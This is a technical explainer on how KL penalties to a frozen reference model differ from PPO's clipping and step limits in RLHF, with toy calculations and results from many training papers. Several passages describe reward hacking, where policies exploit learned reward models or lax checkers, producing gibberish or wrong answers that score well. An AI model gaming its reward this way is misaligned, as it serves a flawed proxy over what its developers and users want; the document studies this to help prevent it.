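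Ziegler and colleagues published samples from a model trained without the KL penalty. They gave the model two unrelated story openings and sampled two continuations for each. All four began with an exclamation mark and "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In a separate run with an entropy bonus, the continuations differed from one another but were still gibberish.

Both runs used PPO's clip, which limited how quickly the model moved toward such text, but the objective still rewarded that text.

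Newer models fail less visibly. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against a learned reward model, using clipping but no reference penalty, and averaged the results over five seeds. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With PPO, it peaked at 27 nats from the starting model, by which point the gold score had risen by 1.20 and the proxy score by 2.35. With GRPO, it peaked at 39 nats, after the gold score had risen by 1.27 and the proxy score by 2.80.

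### When leaving out the penalty did no harm

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, got good results without the penalty, even with a learned reward model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. These made up only 0.2% of the parameters of their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They ran PPO with clipping, three times for each form of the penalty, and a pool of language models compared the answers with those of an older OpenAI model. These are the win rates after 100 steps:

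| Penalty toward the reference | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio (k1), β = 0.02 | 46.7% |
| Log-ratio with negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| None | 48.2% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, did best, so some regularization still helped. But using no regularization was slightly better than using the standard penalty.

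The unpenalized model did drift further from the reference, and by step 180 its KL was about six times that of the model with the standard penalty. Win rates were highest at KLs of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or roughly 10 to 24 nats over a 200-token response, and dropped at larger KLs. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. Their win rate of 48.2% shows that a model can do well after 100 steps without the penalty, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if training continued.

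Some of the changes also don't show up in win rates. When Sun and colleagues asked for short biographies, the unpenalized model wrote longer ones than the model with a KL penalty (218 tokens on average against 171), and a slightly smaller share of its factual claims were correct (38.4% against 39.4%).

They suggest that LoRA itself keeps the model close to its starting point, since most of the weights cannot change. This is plausible, but testing it would require training the full model without a penalty, and they lacked the hardware to do so. The short run and small β could also explain why removing the penalty made so little difference.

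Çağatan and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they varied both restraints in RLHF. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a learned reward model, using either clipping or their quadratic limit, with and without the reference penalty.

| Step limit | β | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | IFEval | Average of six general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
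| Before RLHF | – | 6.5 | 5.22 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Clipping | 0.0001 | 21.8 | 7.25 | 47.0 | 53.1 |
| Clipping | 0 | 22.1 | 8.15 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Quadratic | 0.0001 | 20.1 | 11.26 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 22.5 | 11.55 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

Removing the penalty only slightly changed scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use a language model to judge answers. It lowered scores by 1 to 3 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and by up to 2.6 points on the general benchmarks. Changing the step limit had a larger effect on IFEval and the general benchmarks.

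The penalty had little effect, as expected with β = 0.0001. At that value, a drift of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so the runs with the penalty were close to having none. Most of the decline in the clipped run came from one math benchmark, GSM8K, where the score fell from 81.3% to 68.3%. The published scores include no error estimates, so part of this drop could be chance variation between runs.

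The step limit had an effect, but it didn't necessarily change the best policy. Under clipping, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off, and the responses grew longer. Under the quadratic limit, the reward was still rising steadily. The runs with the quadratic limit may have kept more of the original model's abilities because they had moved less far from that model, and they might have lost more of those abilities with longer training. A developer with a fixed budget would still benefit in either case.

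### Recipes for checkable rewards

Many reasoning models train on tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with a known answer. DAPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues used as a comparison, has no reference penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and math problems, also leaves it out, because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit in the memory of the developers' two H100 GPUs.

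*Aryabhata 2* still limits each policy update. It clips the probability ratio as PPO does but, following DAPO, uses an asymmetric range with a separate upper threshold. Raising that threshold lets the probability of a rare but successful token increase faster.

*Terminal-RSI* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer's command line, derives the anchored optimum for an objective with a reference penalty. It then notes that this result doesn't describe its own "zero-KL clipped PPO objective", where "zero-KL" means there is no reference penalty and "clipped" refers to the step limit.

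Other recent recipes keep both. *GUI-Rise* (2025), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, uses GRPO with clipping and a KL penalty to a reference policy. The paper says the penalty ensures stable policy updates, a role more often attributed to the step limit. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), which trains on several kinds of reasoning task at once, also uses both. It multiplies k3 by the ratio w, the correction Zhang and colleagues recommended for GRPO's penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the reference penalty as typical for RLHF with a learned reward model.

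| Work | Task | Reference penalty | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, runs without clipping | Dialogue | Yes | None in the objective, but only two gradient steps per batch |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO and GRPO | Dialogue | No | Clipping |
| Sun and colleagues, runs without a penalty | Following instructions | No | Clipping |
| Çağatan and colleagues, reasoning runs | Math | No | Clipping or a quadratic penalty |
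| *Aryabhata 2* | Science and math | No | Clipping with a separate upper threshold |
| *Terminal-RSI* | Command-line tasks | No | Clipping |
| *GUI-Rise* | Graphical interfaces | Yes | Clipping |
| *Multi-Task GRPO* | Several reasoning tasks | Yes | Clipping |

A recipe described as "KL-free" usually lacks only the reference penalty and still clips policy updates. Removing the clip as well is a further change to the method, and its risk depends on the number of gradient steps per batch.

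Some runs effectively have neither the penalty nor the per-update limit. Ackermann and colleagues' runs without the penalty took one gradient step per batch, so only the learning rate and early stopping limited how far the policy moved.

### Why the penalty is easier to drop with checkable rewards

One explanation is that checkable rewards are harder to exploit. A learned reward model can give gibberish a high score, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one is much less likely to. Reward design can close some of the remaining loopholes. For example, *Aryabhata 2* multiplies the accuracy score by the format score, so a neatly formatted wrong answer earns nothing.

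This fits the pattern in the experiments. Training without a penalty went wrong against the learned rewards of InstructGPT and of Wang and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues' math models scored higher without a penalty than with a working one. The comparison is imperfect because the math runs used a large β and the studies differ in their models and length of training. The explanation also depends on the checker being accurate, since the policy can exploit a checker that accepts wrong answers as it would a reward model.

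Another explanation is that the policy must be free to move far from the reference model during long training, although in theory a large gain in accuracy requires only a small KL. Suppose the reference model answers a problem correctly 1% of the time. The nearest policy that is always correct produces only the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions. Its KL from the reference is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, however long the responses are.

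A network usually can't learn that policy directly. To write only the correct responses, it would have to predict at each token which continuations lead to a correct answer, which can be as hard as solving the problem. It may instead learn to reason differently, such as by checking its work, and this changes many tokens. A drift of 0.05 nats per token over a 4,000-token response adds up to 200 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 2 points of reward, more than the 1 point for a correct answer, so the change would not be worthwhile. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.2 points, and the change is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

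Long responses therefore make a given β much more restrictive. This is a good reason to use a smaller β for reasoning models, but it doesn't show that the best value is zero.

A policy trained on its own fresh samples may also stay near the starting model without a penalty. The convergence result in *RL's Razor* offers some support for this, as does Lambert's run with β = 0, in which the KL rose and then fluctuated. But the argument weakens as samples get older. The runs by Çağatan and colleagues that collapsed also had no reference penalty, and they did so when training reused responses many times.

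Even with fresh samples, nothing in the objective protects the original model's other behavior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective doesn't include the base model, which allows catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy that has memorized one correct solution to each problem scores the same as one that can still write many. Exact updates would preserve the variety among correct answers, but gradient steps can favor the ones that are already common. A small reference penalty would give the more varied policy a higher score.

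*Aryabhata 2* omits the KL penalty because of a memory limit, which is unrelated to any of these arguments. Some developers leave out the penalty because they don't have enough memory for a second model, so its absence from a recipe isn't by itself evidence that training works better without it.

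## What if the reference is updated, or the old policy is out of date?

If developers keep updating the reference, the reference penalty becomes a kind of step limit that slows the policy down but no longer determines where it settles. An out-of-date old policy causes a different problem, because PPO uses the old policy both to correct for the samples coming from an earlier policy and to limit how far the new policy moves. When the samples are stale, one policy can't serve both purposes well.

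### Replacing the reference every K updates

Suppose a run keeps β fixed but copies the current policy into the reference every K updates. With K = 1, the reference is always the old policy, so the penalty only limits the size of each update. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* does this, using a penalty of weight 0.04 toward the snapshot that generated the batch. If K is larger than the number of updates in the run, the reference never changes, and the penalty is the usual one toward a fixed reference model.

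Between these extremes, assume that each round lasts long enough for the policy to reach that round's optimum. Each round then multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after m rounds it is

π_m(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(m·r(y)/β) / Z_m,

where Z_m makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the anchored optimum for β/m, the equivalence that Ackermann and colleagues derived. As m grows, the effective β falls toward zero, so β no longer bounds the total drift.

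Here are the three responses again, with rounds at β = 3:

| Rounds | Same policy as one run at | Average reward | KL to the reference used in that round | KL to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β = 3 | 0.474 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 3 | β = 1 | 0.811 | 0.031 | 0.252 |
| 6 | β = 0.5 | 1.385 | 0.029 | 1.106 |
| 30 | β = 0.1 | 2.000 | < 0.001 | 2.993 |

A training program that logs the KL to its current reference would never show more than about 0.03 nats here. A developer has to keep the original model and measure the KL to it to see the total drift.

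Shorter rounds let the policy drift faster. With β = 1, η = 1 and ten updates in total, resetting the reference after every update gives the anchored optimum for β = 0.2. Resetting it after every five updates gives roughly the optimum for β = 0.52, and never resetting it gives almost exactly the optimum for β = 1.

This matters most when the reward model makes mistakes. In the earlier example, where the reward model gives C a score of 2 but people would give it −1, one round at β = 2 makes the policy slightly better than the starting model, but a second round makes it worse than the starting model.

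### Resets in a long run

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) periodically reset the reference model to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving over about 16,000 GPU-hours. They trained it on 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic and instruction following, with k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001. They found that as training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss, and the updates shrank. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and restarted the optimizer.

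Even such a small β could hold training back, possibly because k3's push on a token grows with π_ref/π, which has no upper limit. At β = 0.0001, a token that has become 10,000 times less likely than under the reference still gets a push of about 1, as large as a typical advantage. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns all these ratios to 1. This explanation would fit the sudden spikes in KL that Liu, Diao and colleagues saw.

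The training consisted of eight runs. Near the end of the first, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. The second run began with a reset but otherwise kept the same setup, and scores improved again. This is the clearest evidence in the report for resets, but restarting the optimizer could have caused the recovery by itself. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt and the length limit, so the final gains of 14.7% on math, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles can't be attributed to the resets alone.

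### A slowly averaged reference

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, move the reference gradually instead. Their reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

reference weights ← ρ·(reference weights) + (1 − ρ)·(current weights).

The reference stays fixed at ρ = 1 and is always the latest policy at ρ = 0. The paper's best setting was ρ = 0.99 with one averaging step every 10 training steps, so the reference trailed the policy by roughly 1,000 training steps.

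They also analyze how the policy and its average move together, assuming that the reward's gradient g and the curvature f of the KL change slowly. From their equations, with a learning rate of α and averaging at every step, the policy's long-run speed in any one direction is

αg · (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + αβf) per step.

With a fixed reference (ρ = 1), this speed is zero, because the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. With any smaller ρ, the policy keeps moving as long as the reward has a slope. If ρ = 0.99 and αβf = 0.01, for example, the penalty halves the speed. Once the policy stops, the averaged reference catches up with it and the penalty disappears, so an averaged reference does not keep pulling the policy toward the starting model.

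Zhang and Ba first tested the method by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO with a fixed reference scored a mean of 31.2% on seven test sets, and the averaged reference raised this to 34.8%. They then replaced k3 with an estimator that computes the KL exactly over the most likely tokens, and the best version reached 42.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new estimator. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 50.8% to 53.9%.

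They also found that full fine-tuning collapsed without a small KL penalty. An averaged reference was enough to prevent this, which suggests that the penalty helped here by controlling the speed of training. Their tasks had known answers, so the results don't show whether an averaged reference protects against a flawed reward model. Ackermann and colleagues did use a learned reward and a changing reference in their summarization run, but they raised β fivefold to compensate for the resets.

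### Two jobs for the old policy

In textbook PPO, the old policy is both the behaviour policy, which generated the samples, and the proximal policy, from which the step limit measures movement. PPO's clipped objective contains it only inside the ratio w, which hides the two roles. Hilton and colleagues rewrote the objective to separate them:

E[ (π_prox / π_behav) · min( w·advantage, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·advantage ) ], where w = π / π_prox.

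The factor in front corrects for the sample having come from the behavior policy, and the clip limits how far the policy moves from the proximal policy. When clipping has no effect, the two ratios multiply to π/π_behav, which is the correct weight for the sample.

Suppose a batch is a few updates old. The policy gave the token "Certainly" a probability of 0.20 when it generated the response, 0.30 at the start of the current update, and 0.33 now. The token's advantage is positive and ε is 0.2.

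| Policy used as the old one | Weight on the sample | Ratio that PPO clips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recent policy in both roles | 1.10 | 1.10 | Trains on the token with a weight that is a third too small |
| The behaviour policy in both roles | 1.65 | 1.65 | Clips the token |
| One for each role | 1.65 | 1.10 | Trains on the token with the right weight |

Hilton and colleagues compared these three options on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They held back each batch for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. With the recent policy in both roles, even short delays made training highly unstable. With the behaviour policy in both roles, short delays slowed learning, although the extra caution helped once the samples were very old. With the decoupled objective, performance hardly fell until the delay reached about 8 iterations, or more than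 500,000 game steps. At 24 gradient steps per iteration, that delay is nearly 200 gradient steps.

The proximal policy doesn't even need to have played the game. In PPO-EWMA, Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of the policy's weights. Zhang and Ba's reference is also a moving average, but its average age is about 1,000 gradient steps, compared with 8 in PPO-EWMA. PPO-EWMA did slightly better than ordinary PPO on all eight games that had not been used for tuning, and it increased computation by 30%, not counting the computation needed to run the games.

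The age of the proximal policy also explains why PPO is sensitive to batch size. Smaller batches mean more frequent updates, so the proximal policy is more recent and the step limit holds the current policy back more. Hilton and colleagues compensated by lengthening the average and adjusting the learning rate and other settings. They could then cut the number of parallel games from 256 to 1 with little change in final performance.

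### When a different program writes the samples

In language model training, a specialized inference engine usually generates the responses, and a separate program computes the gradients. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a system that trains with 16-bit numbers but samples with 8-bit numbers to save time. The two programs can therefore assign different probabilities to a token even when they hold the same version of the model.

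Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.016. If PPO uses the engine's probability as the old one, the ratio is already 1.6 before the first gradient step. Clipping then removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive.

Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, split the full ratio into two parts:

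π / engine_old = (trainer_old / engine_old) · (π / trainer_old).

The first part is the mismatch between the programs at the same version of the weights, and the second is how far the policy has moved since that version. Guan and colleagues argue that the two parts need separate thresholds. A large mismatch is a problem in either direction, so its limit should be symmetric around 1, whereas PPO's clip depends on the sign of the advantage.

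A technique called IcePop handles the two parts separately. In the version *GLM-5* (2026) describes, training excludes a token if its mismatch ratio is below 1/2 or above 2. Otherwise, it multiplies the token's usual clipped objective by that ratio. This is the decoupled objective with a filter added. The engine is the behaviour policy, and the trainer's copy of the old weights is the proximal policy. The token in the example would stay in the batch with a weight of 1.6. GLM-5's developers dropped the reference penalty from IcePop's original formula to speed up learning, but kept the filter and the clip.

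*Every Step Evolves* (2025) reports an early test of IcePop on a model with 16.8 billion parameters. IcePop improved the AIME 2025 score by more than 14% from a base of 63%, and it consistently outperformed a method that caps the weight of mismatched tokens instead of removing them. When training a trillion-parameter model, ordinary GRPO became unstable as the gap between the two engines widened, and IcePop largely fixed this.

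Developers can sometimes remove the source of the mismatch. One component of GLM-5 selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to attend to. Performance fell drastically within a few training steps when this component ran on fast software that didn't always select the same tokens for the same input. A slightly slower, deterministic version solved the problem.

### When the old weights are gone

IcePop needs the trainer's probabilities under the weights that generated each token. In an asynchronous system, where sampling and training run at the same time, the trainer may have discarded those weights by the time a long response arrives. Different parts of one response can also come from different versions of the model.

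Guan and colleagues compared three substitutes with the exact old weights on simulated customer-service and delivery tasks, using samples at most three versions old. The figures are average success rates in percent for two Qwen3 models.

| Proximal policy | 4B, retail service | 4B, delivery | 30B, retail service | 30B, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later version that is still available | 64.0 | 19.6 | 65.4 | 25.9 |
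| A blend of the engine's and the current probabilities | 64.4 | 19.1 | 65.8 | 20.7 |
| A moving average of the weights, with resets | 65.7 | 25.9 | 67.8 | 28.5 |
| The exact old weights, from saved snapshots | 66.2 | 27.3 | 69.7 | 30.7 |

A blend adds no information beyond the two probabilities that go into it, so limits on the two new ratios amount to a rescaled limit on the original one. The moving average is PPO-EWMA, except that Guan and colleagues set its length according to how old they expect the samples to be and restart it from the current policy when fewer than 90% of tokens pass the filter and the clip. The moving average came close to the exact weights and took 34 seconds of extra time for the larger model, compared with 150 for the snapshots.

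For agent tasks, GLM-5's developers avoided the problem by not using the old weights. They take the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to those the engine recorded, and limit it both above and below.

### Limiting the shift in probability

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the probability ratio is the wrong thing to limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip it at ε = 0.2, although 19% of the total probability has moved.

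Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), replaces this test. It drops a token from the gradient only if the new and old distributions at that position differ by more than a threshold δ and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. Comparing the full distributions would take too much memory, so the simplest version uses the change in the sampled token's probability, which is never larger than the true total variation distance. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

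The table shows where each method stops training on a token, with ε = 0.2 for PPO and δ = 0.15 for the simple version of DPPO.

| Old probability | PPO stops raising it at | DPPO stops raising it at | PPO stops lowering it at | DPPO stops lowering it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.1501 | 0.00008 | No limit |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | No limit | No limit | 0.792 | 0.84 |

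DPPO constrains rare tokens far less than PPO does. Qi and colleagues found that PPO mostly clips rare tokens, many of which, such as "Wait", "Thus" and numbers, are important for reasoning. Removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning faster. However, a rare token that exploits the reward would also become common faster.

Qi and colleagues also extend TRPO's guarantee to training without discounting, where the original bound is infinite. For responses of up to T tokens and rewards of magnitude at most ξ, they bound the surrogate's error by 2ξT(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation distance at any token. With 1,000 tokens and ξ = 1, that distance would have to stay below about 0.00007 to keep the bound below 0.01. Their thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 are therefore practical choices, like PPO's ε, and don't carry the guarantee.

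Their stability test used 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy in training. DPPO nearly reached 100% with four gradient steps per batch, while methods with no step limit collapsed as the mismatch between the engines grew. Ahmadian and colleagues had removed clipping safely with two steps per batch, but taking few steps may not be enough protection when the engines are mismatched.

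A very small share of token updates caused the instability. Qi and colleagues started from a method with no limit on updates and blocked only those that would further lower the probability of a token in a below-average response when that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. The blocked updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, and blocking them stabilized training.

In larger math tests, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores. Later papers accept the idea but question the details. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the change as limiting the absolute shift in a token's probability instead of the relative one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a uniform threshold doesn't account for how divergence accumulates along a response,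 and tightens the limit on later tokens if earlier ones have moved a lot. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) questions the second condition, because the sampled token's ratio may not show whether an update increases the divergence. Raising the probability of a token that is already slightly too likely can bring the distributions closer together if that probability is taken from a token that is far too likely.

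### Which policy should the limit start from?

Hilton and colleagues concluded that any recent policy can serve as the proximal policy, the one the limit is measured from. Qi and colleagues found that the limit has to be measured from the probabilities of the engine that generated the samples. When they changed only this in DPPO and used the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead, the mismatch between the trainer and the engine grew and training collapsed.

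The two findings may be compatible. In the Procgen experiment, the behaviour and proximal policies differed only in age. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, they had the same weights and differed because of the software. A limit measured from the trainer's probabilities leaves out that difference, however large, while one measured from the engine's probabilities includes it. The decoupled runs that collapsed also lacked the filter that IcePop adds for tokens with a large mismatch. Guan and colleagues used such a filter, and their decoupled training worked well with the exact old weights. A direct comparison of DPPO and IcePop on the same model would help settle the question.

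### Why a reference penalty doesn't fix the mismatch

The reference penalty compares the trainer's current policy with the frozen reference and doesn't use the inference engine's probabilities. At the start of a run, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty is zero, but the engine and the trainer already compute different probabilities for the same tokens. Raising β pulls the policy more strongly toward the reference. This can help indirectly by slowing the policy's changes, which makes stale samples less outdated, but the numerical differences between the engine and the trainer remain.

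The mismatch can also distort the penalty. Averaged over the engine's samples, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) equals

KL(engine, π_ref) − KL(engine, π).

The measured KL is therefore lower than the engine's true KL from the reference. It can be negative early in a run, when the policy has moved less from the reference than the two programs differ from each other.

A better step limit doesn't replace the reference penalty either. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a higher reward than GRPO (51.3 against 36.7) and a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval (80.9% against 77.1%). By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but its later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking.

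## What goes wrong when the two are confused?

Confusing the two restraints leads people to change the wrong setting and misjudge what the final model will be like. *From Estimation to Optimization* calls the two KLs "a common source of confusion". The confusion comes partly from the field's notation and vocabulary. Most of the works that contribute to it are correct under their own definitions, but readers go wrong when they assume a symbol or phrase means the same thing in one work as in another.

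### One letter for two penalties, one symbol for two models

*Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses β for the weight on KL(π_old, π), as the original PPO paper does, but most RLHF papers use β for the weight on the KL to the frozen reference. A developer who wants the final model to stay closer to the reference might therefore raise the wrong β. In the three-response example, a step penalty of weight 10 still lets the average reward climb slowly to 2.000, while a reference penalty of the same weight holds it at 0.384.

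The same paper calls the step penalty a "global constraint" because it covers every action the policy could take, while clipping acts only on the sampled ones. A reader could easily take "global" to mean that the penalty covers the whole training run.

The symbol for the old policy causes the opposite problem. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) write π_θold for the frozen pretrained model, α for the weight of the reference penalty and β for an unrelated exponent. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Learning this depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to depart from its pretrained behavior. They weakened the penalty wherever the pretrained model was uncertain, and the model learned much better than with the standard penalty.

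Someone who reimplemented this method with PPO's meaning of π_old would get a penalty that has almost no effect. Vassoyan and colleagues used an algorithm that normally takes one gradient step per batch. At that step the policy still equals its latest snapshot, so the KL between them has zero gradient. Their results also make sense only if π_old is the frozen model. Under the standard penalty, the probabilities of the right digits at critical tokens often fell back to their initial levels, and a penalty toward the latest snapshot would not pull them back there.

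### "Trust region" and "reference policy"

In optimization, a trust region is normally the area around the current solution where an approximation is reliable, and it moves with the solution. Writers on RLHF also use the term for an area around the frozen reference. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the KL to the reference a "trust-region penalty", and Wang and colleagues call the version with a fixed KL budget a trust-region problem. A paper by He and colleagues uses the term for both areas. *TRE* (2026) gives it a third meaning, the set of likely next tokens, which doesn't depend on any second model.

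If the toy policy must stay within 0.252 nats of the reference, its average reward can never exceed 0.811. If the same limit applies to the distance from the latest policy instead, exact updates reach the policy that always answers C on the fourth update. A reader who knows TRPO, whose trust region moves with the policy, could wrongly conclude that a KL penalty to a fixed reference only slows training down.

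The term "reference policy" can be used just as loosely. Zhang and colleagues define it as either the previous iteration's policy or a fixed supervised model. They list several benefits of penalizing the KL to it, including control over the size of updates and protection against catastrophic forgetting. The first benefit comes mainly from comparing with a recent policy and the second from comparing with a fixed one, so a developer who picks one model shouldn't expect every benefit.

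*Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses π_ref for the policy that generated the samples, so its clipped objective contains the ratio π/π_ref. If a programmer put the frozen reference model in that denominator, clipping would limit total drift from the frozen model. The frozen model gives C a probability of 5%, so at ε = 0.2, good samples of C would stop raising its probability at 6% in every update. The correction for old samples would also be wrong, since the frozen model didn't generate them.

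An appendix to the same paper describes a KL penalty to a "fixed reference policy" and gives the old policy as a typical choice. But the old policy is fixed only during one update, so the formula for the anchored optimum gives the policy that this single update would reach if it were exact. It doesn't predict where the whole run settles.

### A penalty "with each training batch"

Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a widely read tutorial from 2022, says that the KL term penalizes the policy for moving away from the initial model "with each training batch". The program does compute the penalty for each batch, but a reader could also take the sentence to mean that the penalty measures how far the policy moved during that batch.

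After 20 exact updates with η = 0.1 and no reference penalty, the toy policy is 1.106 nats from the reference, so at β = 1 the penalty on it would be 1.106 points of reward. Its KL from the policy one update earlier is only about 0.003 nats. Under the per-batch reading, a model could therefore drift any distance from the reference with almost no penalty, provided it drifted slowly.

A careful reader of the tutorial can avoid this mistake, because the tutorial describes PPO's own limit on the update separately and notes that training never changes the initial model. People still make the mistake, though. In one forum discussion of RLHF, a commenter had to point out that PPO already constrains the step size, and that the KL penalty penalizes total divergence from the original supervised model.

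### Many small steps

Introductions to RLHF sometimes present clipping as an alternative to the KL penalty, which suggests that the two serve the same purpose. An older copy of TRL's documentation on Hugging Face gives a related warning, that a very high probability ratio between the new and old policies "will likely cause overoptimization and collapse training later on". A ratio of 200, its example, is a bad sign, but a run whose ratios all stay near 1 can still overoptimize.

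Suppose each update has a KL of only 0.00001 nats. For small moves, KL grows with the square of the distance, so what matters is whether the updates point the same way:

| Updates | KL from the start, same direction | KL from the start, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

Real updates fall between the two patterns, but Gao and colleagues found roughly quadratic growth without a reference penalty, which matches the same-direction column.

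For the same reason, a smaller ε doesn't make the policy that training moves toward more conservative. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* says that a trust region encourages "conservative policy updates", which readers could easily mistake for a claim about the final model. Suppose a hack starts with a probability of one in a million, and training samples it often enough to raise its probability by the full clip range at every update. The hack's probability passes 50% after 72 updates at ε = 0.2 and after 663 updates at ε = 0.02.

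The smaller ε does make a difference in a short run. After 500 updates, about the length of InstructGPT's run, the hack would be at 2% with ε = 0.02. A developer who tested the model then might conclude that the clip range had made it safe. Ziegler and colleagues' style-task runs had about 1,950 iterations, more than enough for the hack to take over.

### Raising β to calm unstable updates

Version 0.4.7 of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists β, the coefficient of the reference penalty, among its "training stability parameters" and notes that it often increases before numerical instabilities. In that version, an adaptive controller raised β whenever the KL to the reference exceeded its target, so a rising β was a warning that the policy was moving away from the reference quickly. The cause could be a learning rate that was too high, which a larger β doesn't correct. The documentation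 could therefore mislead readers into adjusting β when updates become erratic.

Zhao likewise describes β as a parameter that developers tune for stability and alignment strength, but is writing about DPO, which has no old policy. The description doesn't directly apply to PPO, where other settings control the size of an update.

In PPO, a larger β can't help with the first update, when every penalty is still zero. Later on, it can make matters worse, because exact updates with PPO's frozen penalty diverge when βη is above 2. Here is the average reward in the toy case at β = 2.5:

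| Updates | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.384 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.411 |
| 3 | 1.252 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.450 |
| Anchored optimum | 0.503 | 0.503 |

With η = 1, the policy overshoots the optimum by more with each update. At β = 1, the policy would have reached the optimum for that β in a single update with the same step size. Raising β therefore caused the instability, and reducing the step size removes it.

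Real runs mostly use a small β and small steps, so they are unlikely to diverge for this reason. A modest reference penalty can also steady training indirectly, as Zhang and Ba found when full fine-tuning collapsed without one. It makes sense to check the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch first, and to change β only if the total drift from the reference model is too large or too small.

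### Guarantees that belong to one term

*TRE* credits TRPO's limit on each update with "ensuring monotonic improvement", a guarantee that practical TRPO only approximates. The guarantee doesn't apply to a KL penalty toward a fixed model. In the earlier example, that penalty lowered the average reward from its starting value of 1.65. Exact training with the penalty improves the reward minus the penalty.

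A guarantee can also apply only to the reference penalty. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) concerns differential privacy, the property that changing one person's data barely changes the probabilities of a system's outputs. The KL in the title is measured against the pretrained model.

The formula for the anchored optimum shows why such a guarantee is possible. Suppose that changing one person's data changes every reward by at most Δ, and that the reference doesn't depend on that data. Each response's weight, π_ref·exp(r/β), then changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β). The sum that normalizes the weights has the same limit, so no response's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2Δ/β). With Δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that factor is 1.22.

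With only a step limit, the corresponding factor after t exact updates is exp(2Δηt), which keeps growing. At η = 0.1, it is 1.22 after 100 updates, 7.4 after 1,000 and about 485 million after 10,000. A developer who cited the privacy result for a run with clipping and no reference penalty would be relying on a bound that doesn't apply to that run.

### Stopping on the wrong curve

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a table of common RLHF failures and what to inspect for each. The items to inspect include "KL" for overoptimization and "KL spikes" for unstable training, but the table doesn't specify the comparison model for either. The KL for overoptimization should be the KL to the reference model. For unstable training, the KL to the old policy is the more direct measure because it shows which update was too large.

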